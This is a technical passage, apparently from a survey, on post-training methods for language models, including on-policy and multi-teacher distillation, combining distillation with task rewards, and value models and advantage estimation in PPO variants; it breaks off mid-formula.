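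Ding and Zhang then replaced the teacher's scores on the student's unlikely tokens with a constant of −0.5. The student's accuracy on AIME'24 still improved steadily, to about the level of ordinary distillation. With a constant of +0.2, the output became garbled within 40 steps. The negative constant makes the student avoid its own unlikely choices, which include many mistakes at a normal sampling temperature. When Ding and Zhang made the penalty larger where the student was uncertain, accuracy reached 48.85%, compared with 32.08% for distillation and 13.44% before training.

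This seriously challenges the usual explanation of sampled-token distillation, but the evidence is narrow. The test of the constant penalty used one pair of models and a benchmark of 30 problems, with the student's built-in reasoning mode switched off. With that mode on, the untrained student already scored 46.56%. Under the uncertainty-based penalty, the average response grew from about 4,500 tokens to 23,000, so much of the improvement may come from restoring long reasoning that the student had already learned.

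A constant penalty also can't explain why the choice of teacher matters, since it would give the same result for any teacher. The DeepSeek student reached 41.97% with one teacher and 30.20% with another. In the experiment by Strauss and colleagues, the full-vocabulary losses taught a student the names of new programming interfaces, which a constant penalty couldn't have done. Ding and Zhang describe their method as mainly redistributing probability that the student already has. Their ablation is a good reason to include a teacher-free baseline in any study of sampled-token distillation, particularly when the student may have unused abilities.

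### Changing the student, the prompts or the teacher

If student and teacher reason too differently, the developer can first bring the student closer with SFT. Li and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write 200,000 solutions and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on them before on-policy distillation. With this cold start, the student was more accurate throughout distillation than one that started from the base model. The baseline did not get the same amount of training, so the additional data may explain part of the gain.

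Changing the prompts takes less work. When Li and colleagues gave the same problems in the wording the teacher had seen during its reinforcement learning, the student's accuracy rose on all three benchmarks. Problems from the teacher's training set also worked better than an equal number of other mathematics problems, but they made the student's output much less varied. Li and colleagues suggest mixing in unfamiliar problems to prevent this.

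Zhang and colleagues instead train the teacher to recover from the student's mistakes before distillation begins. They cut student responses at random points, have the teacher continue them, and use reinforcement learning to reward right answers. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* filters the student's responses by outcome, and *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives each token its own weight. The table shows average accuracy for these three methods. Their benchmarks differ, so only the two figures in the same row are comparable.

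| Repair | Student | Ordinary distillation | With the repair | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher preparation | Qwen3-4B-Base | 31.52% | 35.30% | 3.8 |
| Teacher preparation | DeepSeek 1.5B, 7B teacher | 30.20% | 33.23% | 3.0 |
| Teacher preparation | DeepSeek 1.5B, JustRL teacher | 41.97% | 42.79% | 0.8 |
| Filtering by outcome | Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.68% | 45.88% | 5.2 |
| Filtering by outcome | Qwen3-8B-Base | 44.34% | 49.43% | 5.1 |
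| Filtering by outcome | DeepSeek 7B | 64.43% | 69.34% | 4.9 |
| Filtering by outcome | Qwen3-4B-Base, programming | 55.04% | 58.97% | 3.9 |
| Token weights | Qwen3-1.7B | 31.05% | 39.07% | 8.0 |
| Token weights | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 53.09% | 59.80% | 6.7 |

After practice on student prefixes, the Qwen teacher's accuracy at solving problems from scratch fell from 60.99% to 54.39%, but its student improved. A control that used reinforcement learning on whole problems, with the same number of updates, raised this student's accuracy by only 0.45 points. In the DeepSeek pairing with the 7-billion-parameter teacher, the same control gained 2.16 points, so practice on student prefixes added less there. Zhang and colleagues ran each experiment once and warn against treating the 0.8-point gain as established.

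### Filtering responses and weighting tokens

The filtering method in *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, called RA-OPD, needs a way to check answers but no extra responses. It averages the teacher's scores over each response. It keeps a correct response if the average is zero or positive, keeps an incorrect one if the average is zero or negative, and discards the rest. It then trains on the remaining responses with ordinary distillation. The check added about 2% to the training time.

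Although the rule is symmetrical, it discarded mostly right responses in the run with Qwen3-8B-Base. Under reverse KL the average score is usually negative, and in that run it was negative for 94% of responses. RA-OPD discarded 49% of all responses. At most 6% could have been wrong responses with a positive average, so at least 43% must have been right responses that the teacher rated lower than the student did. The student therefore trained mostly on its wrong responses, which is consistent with Armandpour and colleagues' finding that guidance is better aligned on those. The training problems still included many that the student could solve.

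A student trained only on the discarded responses still reached 43.41%, close to the 44.34% of ordinary distillation and well above the 26.30% of the untrained model. Removing only the right responses with negative averages gained 0.97 points, and removing only the wrong ones with positive averages gained 1.49. Removing both gained 5.09 points, much more than the 2.46 points from adding the separate gains, so the size of the combined effect is worth checking in repeated runs.

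Filtering treats all tokens in a response alike. Chen and colleagues' method, RAD, estimates whether following the teacher on each token would raise the reward. It makes a trial update and has the updated student answer a new batch of problems. RAD uses the graded answers to find which change to the student's parameters would improve its accuracy. It then gives each token in the original batch a weight between −1 and 1, according to how well the token's distillation update matches that change. A negative weight reverses the teacher's advice. RAD then discards the trial update and trains the original student with these token weights.

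The weights have to be on the right tokens. On four of the benchmarks, the 1.7-billion-parameter student reached 32.71% accuracy with RAD, but only 6.35% when Chen and colleagues shuffled the weights within each response. Without negative weights, it reached 25.00%. Much of the result therefore comes from the ability to reverse the teacher, which makes RAD partly a form of reinforcement learning that takes the teacher's scores as input.

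Chen and colleagues gave RAD half as many updates as ordinary distillation, so that both methods used the same number of student responses. RAD still took 17% longer with the smaller student and more than twice as long with the larger one. With the larger student, RAD scored 2.5 points above GRPO, which uses no teacher, while ordinary distillation scored 4.2 points below GRPO.

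## Combining several experts, and experts with task rewards

The methods described so far use one teacher at a time, but developers usually want a single model with many skills. Each skill needs its own kind of reinforcement learning (RL). Developers can reward a model for correct final answers in mathematics and for passing tests in software, but open-ended writing needs a judge with a list of criteria. When one model trains on all of these, improving one skill often worsens another, which researchers call the see-saw effect.

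Mixed RL puts prompts from every domain into the same batches, so the domains compete over the same weights at each update. Cascaded RL trains on one domain after another, and later stages can undo gains from earlier ones. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a cascade of instruction following, then mathematics, then software engineering, accuracy in mathematics fell during the software stage.

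### One specialist per domain

Their alternative, multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), trains the skills separately and combines them at the end:

1. The developer fine-tunes a base model on examples from every domain.
2. Copies of this SFT model go through RL, one copy per domain, each with its own rewards and settings. These specialists become the teachers and do not change again.
3. The student starts from the same SFT model and writes a response to a prompt from one of the domains.
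4. The prompt's domain label selects the specialist, which scores every token of the response.
5. The student updates on the log ratio of the two models' probabilities, as in the basic algorithm, with each score limited to between −5 and 5.

Ma and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters. The table shows the share of each specialist's improvement over the SFT model that the combined model kept. A score of 100% means it matched the specialist.

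| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software engineering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPD | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| Mixed RL | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
| Merging by task arithmetic | 73% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
| SFT on the specialists' responses | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
| Cascaded RL | 57% | 98% | 78% | 78% |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 40% | 33% | 25% | 33% |

Task arithmetic subtracts the SFT model's weights from each specialist's, then adds all the differences to the SFT model's weights. It needs no further training and came close to mixed RL's performance. Plain averaging of the same specialists lost most of what they had learned.

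MOPD's lead over mixed RL is less certain than its leads over the other methods. Nearly two thirds of that lead comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, where MOPD solved 50.4% and mixed RL solved 48.8%, a difference of eight problems. Each model tried each problem once. In mathematics, the two averages differ by less than 0.2 points.

MOPD levelled off after about 25,000 responses in instruction following and 30,000 in software engineering, whereas mixed RL needed 150,000 to 180,000 per domain. But training the specialists had already taken about 500,000 responses in total, roughly as many as the whole mixed run. A stronger practical argument for MOPD than the saving in responses is that separate teams can train the specialists at the same time, and a failed run delays only one specialist.

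The specialists' common origin mattered. When Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much stronger model, the student's average mathematics score ended slightly lower than it started. With a loss that used the teacher's 64 most probable tokens, the student's accuracy fell below 1%. At the start of training, the KL divergence from the outside teacher was about 0.19 per token, compared with 0.04 for the specialist. Qwen's own small models learned from the same 235-billion-parameter model, but they had first trained on text written by a teacher, which probably brought them closer to it.

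Researchers can also repeat the process. Ma and colleagues gave the combined student more RL in mathematics and instruction following, then distilled the new specialists back into it. The student's average rose from 94% to 99% of the original specialists' improvement.

### Losses and unbalanced feedback

Xiaomi used MOPD for MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) compares the student with the best teacher available for each benchmark. That teacher was sometimes an SFT model or the student's starting version.

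| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| Arena-Hard (hard prompts) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The student roughly matched its teachers in mathematics and programming, but it closed only about a third of the gap with its teacher in web research and got worse at creative writing. Ma and colleagues omit the web research and creative writing benchmarks from the MiMo results they present, so the method looks more consistent than it was.

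Transfer may be uneven because some teachers influence the student more than others. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) reports tests on Qwen3.5 models of three sizes in which the MOPD student did no better than one taught by the best single specialist and gained little of the mathematics specialist's advantage. The instruction-following specialist's scores varied several times as much as the mathematics specialist's, so they dominated the updates. Dividing each domain's scores by their measured spread helped, mainly because it weakened the instruction-following feedback. Fixed weights close to those based on the measured spread worked about as well, so a developer may need to measure the spread only once.

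*Branch and Consolidate* (2026) describes two other precautions. The student can start from the specialists' merged weights, which brings its predictions closer to theirs before distillation begins. A frozen copy of this starting model can serve as another teacher, to protect abilities that no specialist covers.

### How released models use several teachers

By mid-2026, several developers had built their training around this method. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, attribute its spread partly to conflicts within mixed RL and partly to the ease of dividing work among teams. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) adds that the teachers are usually the same size as the student and come from the same base model, so they are useful because of their specialisation rather than their size.

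The Chinese company Z.ai trained GLM-5 with a cascade of reasoning, agentic and general RL, in that order. According to *GLM-5* (2026), a final distillation stage then recovers skills that faded along the way. The teachers are checkpoints from the end of earlier stages, and the prompts come from the data on which each teacher trained. Because the teacher supplies the advantage, the student samples only one response per prompt, not the group that GRPO needs.

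DeepSeek made a larger change. For its V3.2 model, it had trained six specialists, fine-tuned one model on their responses and finished with mixed RL. For V4, distillation from more than ten specialists replaced the mixed RL stage entirely. Some of the specialists differ in how long they reason as well as in their subject. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the loss as

w₁ KL(S ‖ E₁) + w₂ KL(S ‖ E₂) + …

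where E₁, E₂ and so on are the specialists and the weights w reflect their importance. If every specialist guided every prompt, this sum would pull the student towards a compromise between them. DeepSeek intends each task to follow the relevant specialist instead, such as the mathematics expert on a mathematics problem.

DeepSeek compares probabilities over the whole vocabulary because it found sampled-token scores noisy and often unstable. To save memory, it stores the output of each teacher's last internal layer and recalculates the probabilities as needed. Ma and colleagues found that using only the sampled tokens worked slightly better than using the teacher's 64 most likely tokens. DeepSeek's specialist teachers each went through their own fine-tuning before RL, so they may differ more from the student than Ma and colleagues' teachers did, which would make the information from additional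 tokens more useful.

Nvidia has used multi-teacher distillation in two models. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models that adopted it, whereas the first Nemotron-Cascade relied on cascaded RL. Nemotron 3 Ultra uses more than ten teachers and runs two rounds of distillation, refreshing the teachers for the second.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. Its developers trained nine experts, one for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort (Diogenes / Oratis, *Kimi K3*). The student learns from the expert for the relevant domain and effort level, with a limit on the size of each token's score (the newsletter arxiviq, *Kimi K3*).

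Later recipes differ mainly in how many teachers they use and how much of the teachers' output they use. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists of 250 billion parameters each, which are loaded into processor memory in turn. *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven specialists that score only the sampled tokens. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two teachers, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation.

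| Model (2026) | Teachers | Teacher's signal |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash (January) | RL specialists, an SFT model and the starting student | Sampled token, plus task reward |
| GLM-5 (February) | Checkpoints from earlier stages | Sampled token |
| DeepSeek-V4 (April) | More than ten specialists | Full vocabulary |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Nine specialists | Score per token, with a limit |
| Solar Open 2 (July) | Twelve specialists | Full vocabulary |
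| Motif 3 (August) | Seven specialists | Sampled token |
| Beam (November) | Two specialists | Full vocabulary |

Not all models use this method. MAI-Thinking-1 (June 2026) combines three specialists through SFT on their responses and then continues with RL. These reports describe complete recipes for different base models, so we can't tell from the finished models' scores which form of distillation works best.

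### Choosing the teacher token by token

Most of these systems choose one teacher for a whole response, although a single response can need several skills. A programming answer might begin with a mathematical argument and end with code. Wei, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility Matters*, study three ways to choose again at every token:

- **By section.** A reasoning model can guide the student's reasoning and a coding specialist the code that follows.
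- **By confidence.** The teacher whose probabilities are most concentrated takes the lead. This rule comes from an earlier method called H-OPD, which chooses between a text-only teacher and one that also processes images.
- **By similarity.** The teacher whose probabilities or internal representations are closest to the student's takes the lead.

The method can also mix the teachers. If Sᵢ is teacher i's score under one of these rules, its weight is

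wᵢ = exp(Sᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ / τ)

A small τ gives nearly all the weight to the highest-scoring teacher.

The rules can favour different teachers. Suppose the student starts 5 + 2 × 3 with "5 + 2" 60% of the time and "2 × 3" 30% of the time. One teacher gives these openings probabilities of 5% and 90%, while a second gives them 40% and 50%. Weighting by confidence favours the first teacher, with a weight of 63% at τ = 1 and more than 99% at τ = 0.1. Weighting by similarity favours the second, whose probabilities are much closer to the student's. The first teacher's correction is larger, but the second's may be easier for the student to follow.

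Wei and colleagues prove that the best possible token-by-token choice of teacher does at least as well, on their measure, as one fixed teacher. This is true almost by definition, because always choosing the same teacher is one of the options. The proof doesn't provide a rule for finding the best choice. Choosing the more confident teacher works well only when that teacher is right. For two equally confident teachers, Wei and colleagues show in a simplified model that the student learns faster from the one whose internal representations are more similar to its own.

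In experiments on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, choosing token by token improved pass@k by 10 percentage points or more on some tasks. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, so it rises with variety as well as accuracy. A gain in pass@k doesn't guarantee a similar gain when the model has only one attempt.

### Adding a task reward

By default, MiMo-V2-Flash adds a task reward to the specialist's scores in a weighted sum:

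cₜ = log [T(yₜ | sₜ) / S(yₜ | sₜ)] + α A

Here A is the response's advantage from a task reward, as in GRPO, and α sets its weight. The sum works much like RLHF, except that the KL penalty uses the specialist instead of the SFT model. A larger α lets the student move further from the specialist to get more reward.

Suppose one of four attempts at the sum is right, so A is +1.73 for that attempt and −0.58 for the others, and α is 1. If the right attempt opened in an unusual way that the teacher scored at −0.69, the total for that opening is +1.04, so training reinforces it despite the teacher's low score. In a wrong attempt, "5 + 2" goes from −2.48 to −3.06, which is also reasonable. But the final "21" goes from −0.03 to −0.61, although it followed correctly from the earlier mistake. Adding the reward therefore corrects some of the teacher's bad advice but brings back part of the credit-assignment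 problem. If A is computed as in GRPO, the student must also go back to writing several responses to each prompt.

A developer can instead use the reward to decide which parts of the teacher's advice to apply, as with the filters and token weights in the previous section.

The third option is to use the two signals in separate stages. Motif 3's developers train the specialists with task rewards, then turn those rewards off during distillation. RL can also follow distillation, an order that *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026) argues for in models that reason about images as well as text. Distillation merges the skills first, so RL doesn't have to merge them while also improving reasoning. Task rewards can also improve the model beyond the limits that its teachers place on distillation.

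Some support comes from Meta's Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that learned from the larger Muse Spark. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) reports that distillation before RL consistently gave better final results than going straight from SFT to RL. The distillation stage also gave the student access to a stronger model, so the benefit may not come from the order alone.

In safety training, a teacher's feedback can preserve what the model already does well. SecOPD uses a teacher this way while training a model to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. Without the teacher's feedback, the model could become safer by ignoring the documents it is supposed to work with.

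### Going beyond the teacher

Ordinary distillation aims to match the teacher, so any lead over it is a by-product. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, change the target. They begin by rewriting the aim of on-policy distillation with a third model, the reference R, which is usually the student before training. Minimising the reverse KL between student and teacher is the same as maximising

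E[log (T / R)] − KL(S ‖ R)

where T and R are the probabilities of a whole response and E averages over the student's responses. The first term acts as a reward for responses that the teacher favours more than the reference does. The second keeps the student near the reference. In ordinary distillation, the two have equal weight, and R cancels out.

Their method, Generalized On-Policy Distillation, multiplies the reward term by a factor λ. The best student then satisfies

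S ∝ T × (T / R)^(λ−1)

With λ = 1, the student matches the teacher. With λ between 0 and 1, it ends up between the reference and the teacher. With λ above 1, it moves past the teacher, continuing in the direction from the reference to the teacher. If the teacher is the reference model after RL, that direction is the change RL made, so the student exaggerates it.

The coefficient for each token becomes

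cₜ = log (T / S) + (λ − 1) log (T / R)

with all three probabilities now for that token. In the running example, the reference starts with "2 × 3" 30% of the time and the teacher 90%. Once the student also reaches 90%, the first term is zero and ordinary distillation stops. With λ = 1.25, the second term still adds 0.27, so the probability keeps rising and settles at about 94.5%. This helps if RL moved the teacher in the right direction but not far enough. If the teacher also picked up a bad habit, the method strengthens that too.

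Yang and colleagues used RL to train two specialists from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one in mathematics and one in programming, then distilled both back into the original model. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics and three programming benchmarks.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4% | 52.4% |
| Specialist in that domain | 46.0% | 61.2% |
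| One teacher, λ = 1 | 46.5% | 60.8% |
| One teacher, λ = 1.25 | 48.0% | 62.1% |
| Both teachers, SFT on their responses | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| Both teachers, λ = 1 | 46.4% | 60.6% |
| Both teachers, λ = 1.25 | 47.7% | 62.0% |

With λ = 1.25, a single student beat both specialists on all seven benchmarks. An undertrained teacher doesn't fully explain the student's advantage, because 100 more steps of RL raised the mathematics specialist only to 46.9%, while 50 steps of distillation with λ = 1.25 reached 48.0%. But the gains are small, and Yang and colleagues chose 1.25 after comparing several values on the same benchmarks, which makes the result somewhat optimistic.

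Raising λ to 1.5 could make training unstable and lower accuracy. Some tokens have a very large ratio of T to R for reasons unrelated to quality, and a high λ encourages the student to exploit them. Responses also got longer as λ increased.

A teacher larger than the student makes the choice of reference harder. If the reference is the small student, the ratio of T to R mixes what the teacher learned from RL with every other difference between the two models. Using the teacher's own version from before RL isolates what it learned from RL. This takes more computation, but it gave consistently better results when a 1.7-billion-parameter student learned from the 4-billion-parameter specialists. Yang and colleagues could not try it with a 30-billion-parameter teacher because they had no access to its earlier version. With that teacher, a 4-billion-parameter student averaged 45.3% in mathematics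 at λ = 1.25, up from 42.6% under ordinary distillation but still far below the teacher's 59.7%.

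## Critics that predict how the rest of the text will turn out

A value model reads the student's unfinished response and predicts the reward the finished one will get. If the prediction falls when the student adds a token, that token probably made the response worse. Unlike a teacher, a value model doesn't have to be better than the student at anything or reason in a way that suits the student, because it doesn't offer its own continuation.

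### From one reward to a signal for each token

For a response that earns a reward R when it is finished, the two quantities behind the advantage are

V(s) = E[R | s]

Q(s, a) = E[R | s, a]

where E averages over the ways the student might finish the text. If R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, V(s) is the student's chance of success. Adding a token always produces the same new prefix, so Q(sₜ, yₜ) equals V(sₜ₊₁), and a token's advantage is simply the change in value that it causes.

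The true values are unknown, so PPO uses the value model's predictions in their place. The result is the temporal-difference (TD) error:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ is any reward given right after token yₜ, and γ discounts later rewards. V is zero once the response has ended. Developers of language models usually set γ to 1 and give the whole reward at the last token. If we ignore the KL penalty, δₜ is then the change in the prediction, except at the last token, where it is the reward minus the last prediction.

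Suppose the student answers 5 + 2 × 3 with "First, 5 + 2 = 7, 7 × 3 = 21", which we split into four pieces: "First,", "5 + 2", "= 7, 7 × 3 =" and "21". The value model predicts a 0.7 chance of success from the question alone and still 0.7 after "First,". The prediction drops to 0.2 after "5 + 2" and stays there until the final answer, which earns 0. Each piece is scored by the change from the previous value, so "5 + 2" gets −0.5. "21" gets −0.2 because, until then, the student still had a predicted 0.2 chance of correcting the mistake. The other two pieces get 0.

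These errors add up to −0.7, the reward minus the first prediction. *OPPO* (2026) treats this total as fixed, so the later predictions only determine each token's share.

### How far to trust the predictions

TD errors are only as good as the value model. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds later errors to each token's own, with decreasing weight:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. The formula has the same form as the discounted distillation loss, with TD errors in place of log ratios.

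| Text added | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, | 0 | −0.65 | −0.70 |
| 5 + 2 | −0.50 | −0.68 | −0.70 |
| = 7, 7 × 3 = | 0 | −0.19 | −0.20 |
| 21 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

With λ = 0, each token gets only its own TD error. This assigns blame to the right tokens if the value model's predictions are right, but Shen and colleagues note that an imperfect value model biases the estimate, and collecting more rollouts doesn't remove that bias.

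With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave R − V(sₜ). A wrong prediction can't bias the average update here, because V(sₜ) is the same whichever token the student writes next. But individual updates are noisy. "First," gets the same −0.70 as the mistake, and only other rollouts in which "First," leads to a right answer can correct this.

### Value models and reward models

A reward model and a value model both read text and return a number. The reward model scores a finished response and normally stays fixed during reinforcement learning. The value model predicts that score from a partial response, and the correct prediction depends on the model that will finish the text. If the student learns to correct its mistake after writing "5 + 2 = 7", the value of that prefix rises, although the reward for answering "21" hasn't changed.

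The value model therefore must keep learning alongside the student. Its usual loss is the squared difference between its prediction at each prefix and the final reward. Every prefix of a failed response has a target of 0, including those before the mistake, so the model needs successful responses with similar openings to learn that an opening is sound.

### From actor-critic translation to RLHF

In *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction*, Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues (2016) trained a critic for text generation well before RLHF. The actor, which corrected spelling or translated sentences, was a recurrent network, the usual text model before transformers. The critic was a second recurrent network that also saw the reference answer, which was legitimate because the critic is needed only during training. It predicted the score the actor itself would get, whereas AggreVaTe's values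 measure how well an expert would finish.

The critic estimated Q for every possible next token, so the update could raise or lower the probability of all of them, not just the one the actor had sampled. The critic was trained to predict the immediate reward plus its own average prediction for the next step. Learning from its own later predictions, which is called bootstrapping, made training fragile. Training needed a slowly changing copy of the critic to supply the targets and a penalty to keep the critic from overestimating the values of rare tokens. Bahdanau and colleagues also trained the critic on a frozen actor before training the two together.

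The method beat supervised training on both tasks. On sentences clipped to 30 characters, with half the characters replaced at random, it cut the character error rate from 40.87% to 37.0%. In German–English translation, it raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, from 19.33 to 21.66. A variant that used the critic's prediction only as a baseline, subtracting it from the actual final score, reached 22.24. On a much larger English–French dataset, the actor-critic method did better than the variant, scoring 30.85 against 29.83 when both also used a supervised loss. The actor-critic method corresponds roughly to low λ and the variant to high λ, and neither was reliably better.

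In RLHF, PPO uses a simpler critic that predicts one value per prefix and usually gets only the input that the student gets. Developers often start it from the SFT model or the reward model, replacing the layer that predicts tokens with one that outputs a number.

### Checking predictions against repeated completions

A prefix of text is easy to restart, so researchers can measure its value directly by having the student finish it many times. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, did this 256 times for each reasoning step in solutions to MATH problems by a 7-billion-parameter model. The average reward gives the true value to within about 0.03, and they compared PPO's value model with it in three ways:

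- **Accuracy.** The share of predictions within 0.05 of the true value started low and rose to about 65% during training. The value model often rated hopeless prefixes as good and good ones as hopeless.
- **Ranking.** Given five possible next steps from the same prefix, the value model picked the best one about as often as chance for most of training, and only slightly more often later.
- **Position.** Its errors grew towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the value model can rely on memory there.

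PPO's value model explained 70% to 90% of the variance in returns, so it looked well trained by the standard measure of a critic's quality. But a critic can do well on that measure by telling easy problems from hard ones, even if it can't tell a good step from a bad one on the same problem. PPO's critic failed at ranking steps on the same problem, which is the more relevant test for credit assignment.

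VinePPO replaces the value model with fresh completions during training. The student finishes the text nine times from the start of each reasoning step, and the average reward is the estimated value at that point. Every token in a step gets the same credit, equal to the change in estimated value over the step, so the credit is finer than GRPO's but coarser than a separate number for each token. With nine completions, the estimate for a prefix with even odds of success is typically off by about 0.17. Even so, 70% to 90% of VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of the true value, which must be largely because the outcome from most prefixes is nearly certain.

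Each VinePPO training iteration took up to twice as long as PPO's with the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long with a 1.1-billion-parameter one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in less total time, by factors of about 1.5 and 3, and then exceeded it. The two methods differed only in how they estimated values, so this is good evidence that better credit assignment helps. Zhang points out that the computation grows with both the number of restarting points and the number of completions. The method would be much harder to run on responses of tens of thousands of tokens.

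### What GRPO gives up

GRPO estimates only one value per prompt. Its group average is an estimate of V at the question, before the student has written anything. In the example above, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, every token gets the full −0.7 instead of a share of it, so the harmless "First," counts as much as the mistake.

Training without a critic saves a lot of memory. In the VinePPO experiments, the critic for the 7-billion-parameter model took 112 gigabytes by itself, and dropping it loses little if its rankings are close to chance. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) observes that critic-free methods have become the default for language models, although critics dominate in most other reinforcement learning.

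GRPO may also recover some of the lost credit because undeserved updates cancel out over many rollouts. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) used repeated completions to measure how much better each token was than the alternatives at the same prefix. The gap in value between tokens that training promoted and tokens it suppressed widened with every update. A value model is meant to achieve the same separation with fewer rollouts.

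### Repairing the value model

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue et al., 2025) traces PPO's outright failure on long reasoning to two faults in how developers train the value model.

The first fault comes from starting the value model as a copy of the reward model. A reward model learns to score complete responses, so it tends to score unfinished ones lower the less complete they are. When these scores are used as values, they rise steadily along the response, and nearly every token appears to be an improvement. GAE adds up the later increases, so it overestimates the advantages of the earliest tokens the most. The student then learns to write shorter responses and loses its long reasoning. The remedy is to train the value model on the frozen student's responses before reinforcement learning begins.

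The second fault is the usual λ of 0.95. For a token 100 tokens before the end, the weight on the final reward is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. If the value model's targets use this λ, training fits its early predictions almost entirely to its later ones. Yuan and colleagues set λ to 1 for training the value model and kept a lower λ for the student's advantages.

With a limit of 8,000 tokens, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 41.9% on AIME when trained with the repaired method, VC-PPO, compared with 35.8% with GRPO and 5.6% with ordinary PPO. Setting λ to 1 for the student as well as for the value model lowered accuracy to 29.4%. That setting uses the value model only as a baseline, so the drop suggests that the repaired predictions were good enough for bootstrapping to help.

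*VAPO* (2025), from the same group at ByteDance, makes λ depend on the length l of the response:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × l)

This gives a λ of 0.98 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. Each token's advantage then depends mainly on the TD errors over the next 5% or so of the response, which is about 50 tokens in the first case and 500 in the second. With λ fixed at 0.95, the span would be about 20 tokens at any length. The final reward still has almost no direct weight in the advantages of the first tokens of a long response, so these rely on the value model's predictions. The table shows how removing each of VAPO's changes to PPO affects its AIME'24 score.

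| Version | AIME'24 score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| DAPO (no critic) | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| without value pretraining | 11 |
| without separate λ for critic and student | 33 |
| without length-dependent λ | 45 |
| without a higher upper clipping limit | 46 |
| without equal weight for every token | 53 |
| without an extra loss on correct responses | 54 |
| without several responses per prompt | 55 |

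Value pretraining mattered most. Only part of VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO, a successor to GRPO, is due to the critic. DAPO already had the higher clipping limit, equal token weights and several responses per prompt, but not the extra loss on correct responses. Without that loss, VAPO scores 54 on the 30-problem benchmark, compared with DAPO's 50, so four points is a fairer estimate of the critic's contribution.

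A higher score also doesn't prove that the critic has learned to tell good tokens from bad ones. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) lists the fidelity of the value function among the method's open questions. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) checked whether the value model in ordinary PPO predicted rises and falls in the chance of success where repeated completions showed them. It was right 50.34% of the time early in training and 45.91% at the end. In one answer, a false claim that x = 0 was the only solution cut the true chance of success by 0.992, while the value model predicted a gain of 0.036.

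Their remedy changes what the value model outputs. By Bayes' rule, a token changes the log-odds of success by

log [P(token | success) / P(token | failure)]

where both probabilities are for that token at the same prefix. In the running example, the fall from 0.7 to 0.2 means that "5 + 2" is about nine times as common at that point in responses that fail as in those that succeed. TPPO's value model outputs one such change per token and adds them up to get the value, while still learning only from final outcomes.

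TPPO beat PPO by 7.0 and 8.4 points on aggregate mathematics scores with two Qwen3 base models. But in a test with a frozen student, its value model predicted the direction of change correctly only 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard value model with the same loss. For changes that stood out from sampling noise, the figures were 53.9% and 51.1%. This improvement is real but seems too small to account for the whole gain in accuracy.

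Other recent work gives the critic more to base its prediction on. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), the critic is a language model that reasons about the partial solution before stating a value. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026), the critic reads up to 32 other responses to the same prompt. Like the reference answer in Bahdanau's critic, these responses provide information that is not in the prompt. The critic became more accurate with each increase in the number of responses, but slowly. The reported scaling exponent of −0.16 implies that doubling the number of responses cuts the error by about a tenth.

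### Training a reward model to act as a value model

If a reward model's scores for unfinished text are what spoils the value model, another solution is to fix those scores at the source. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trains a reward model so that its score for every prefix predicts its score for the finished response:

r(sₖ) = E[r(y) | sₖ]

Here r(sₖ) is the score after k tokens and r(y) the score of the whole response. The method, temporally coherent reward modelling (TCRM), keeps the standard loss, which compares the final scores of a preferred and a rejected response. It adds two penalties for each response:

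0.01 × Σₖ (r(sₖ) − r(y))² + 0.1 × Σₖ (r(sₖ) − r(sₖ₊₁))²

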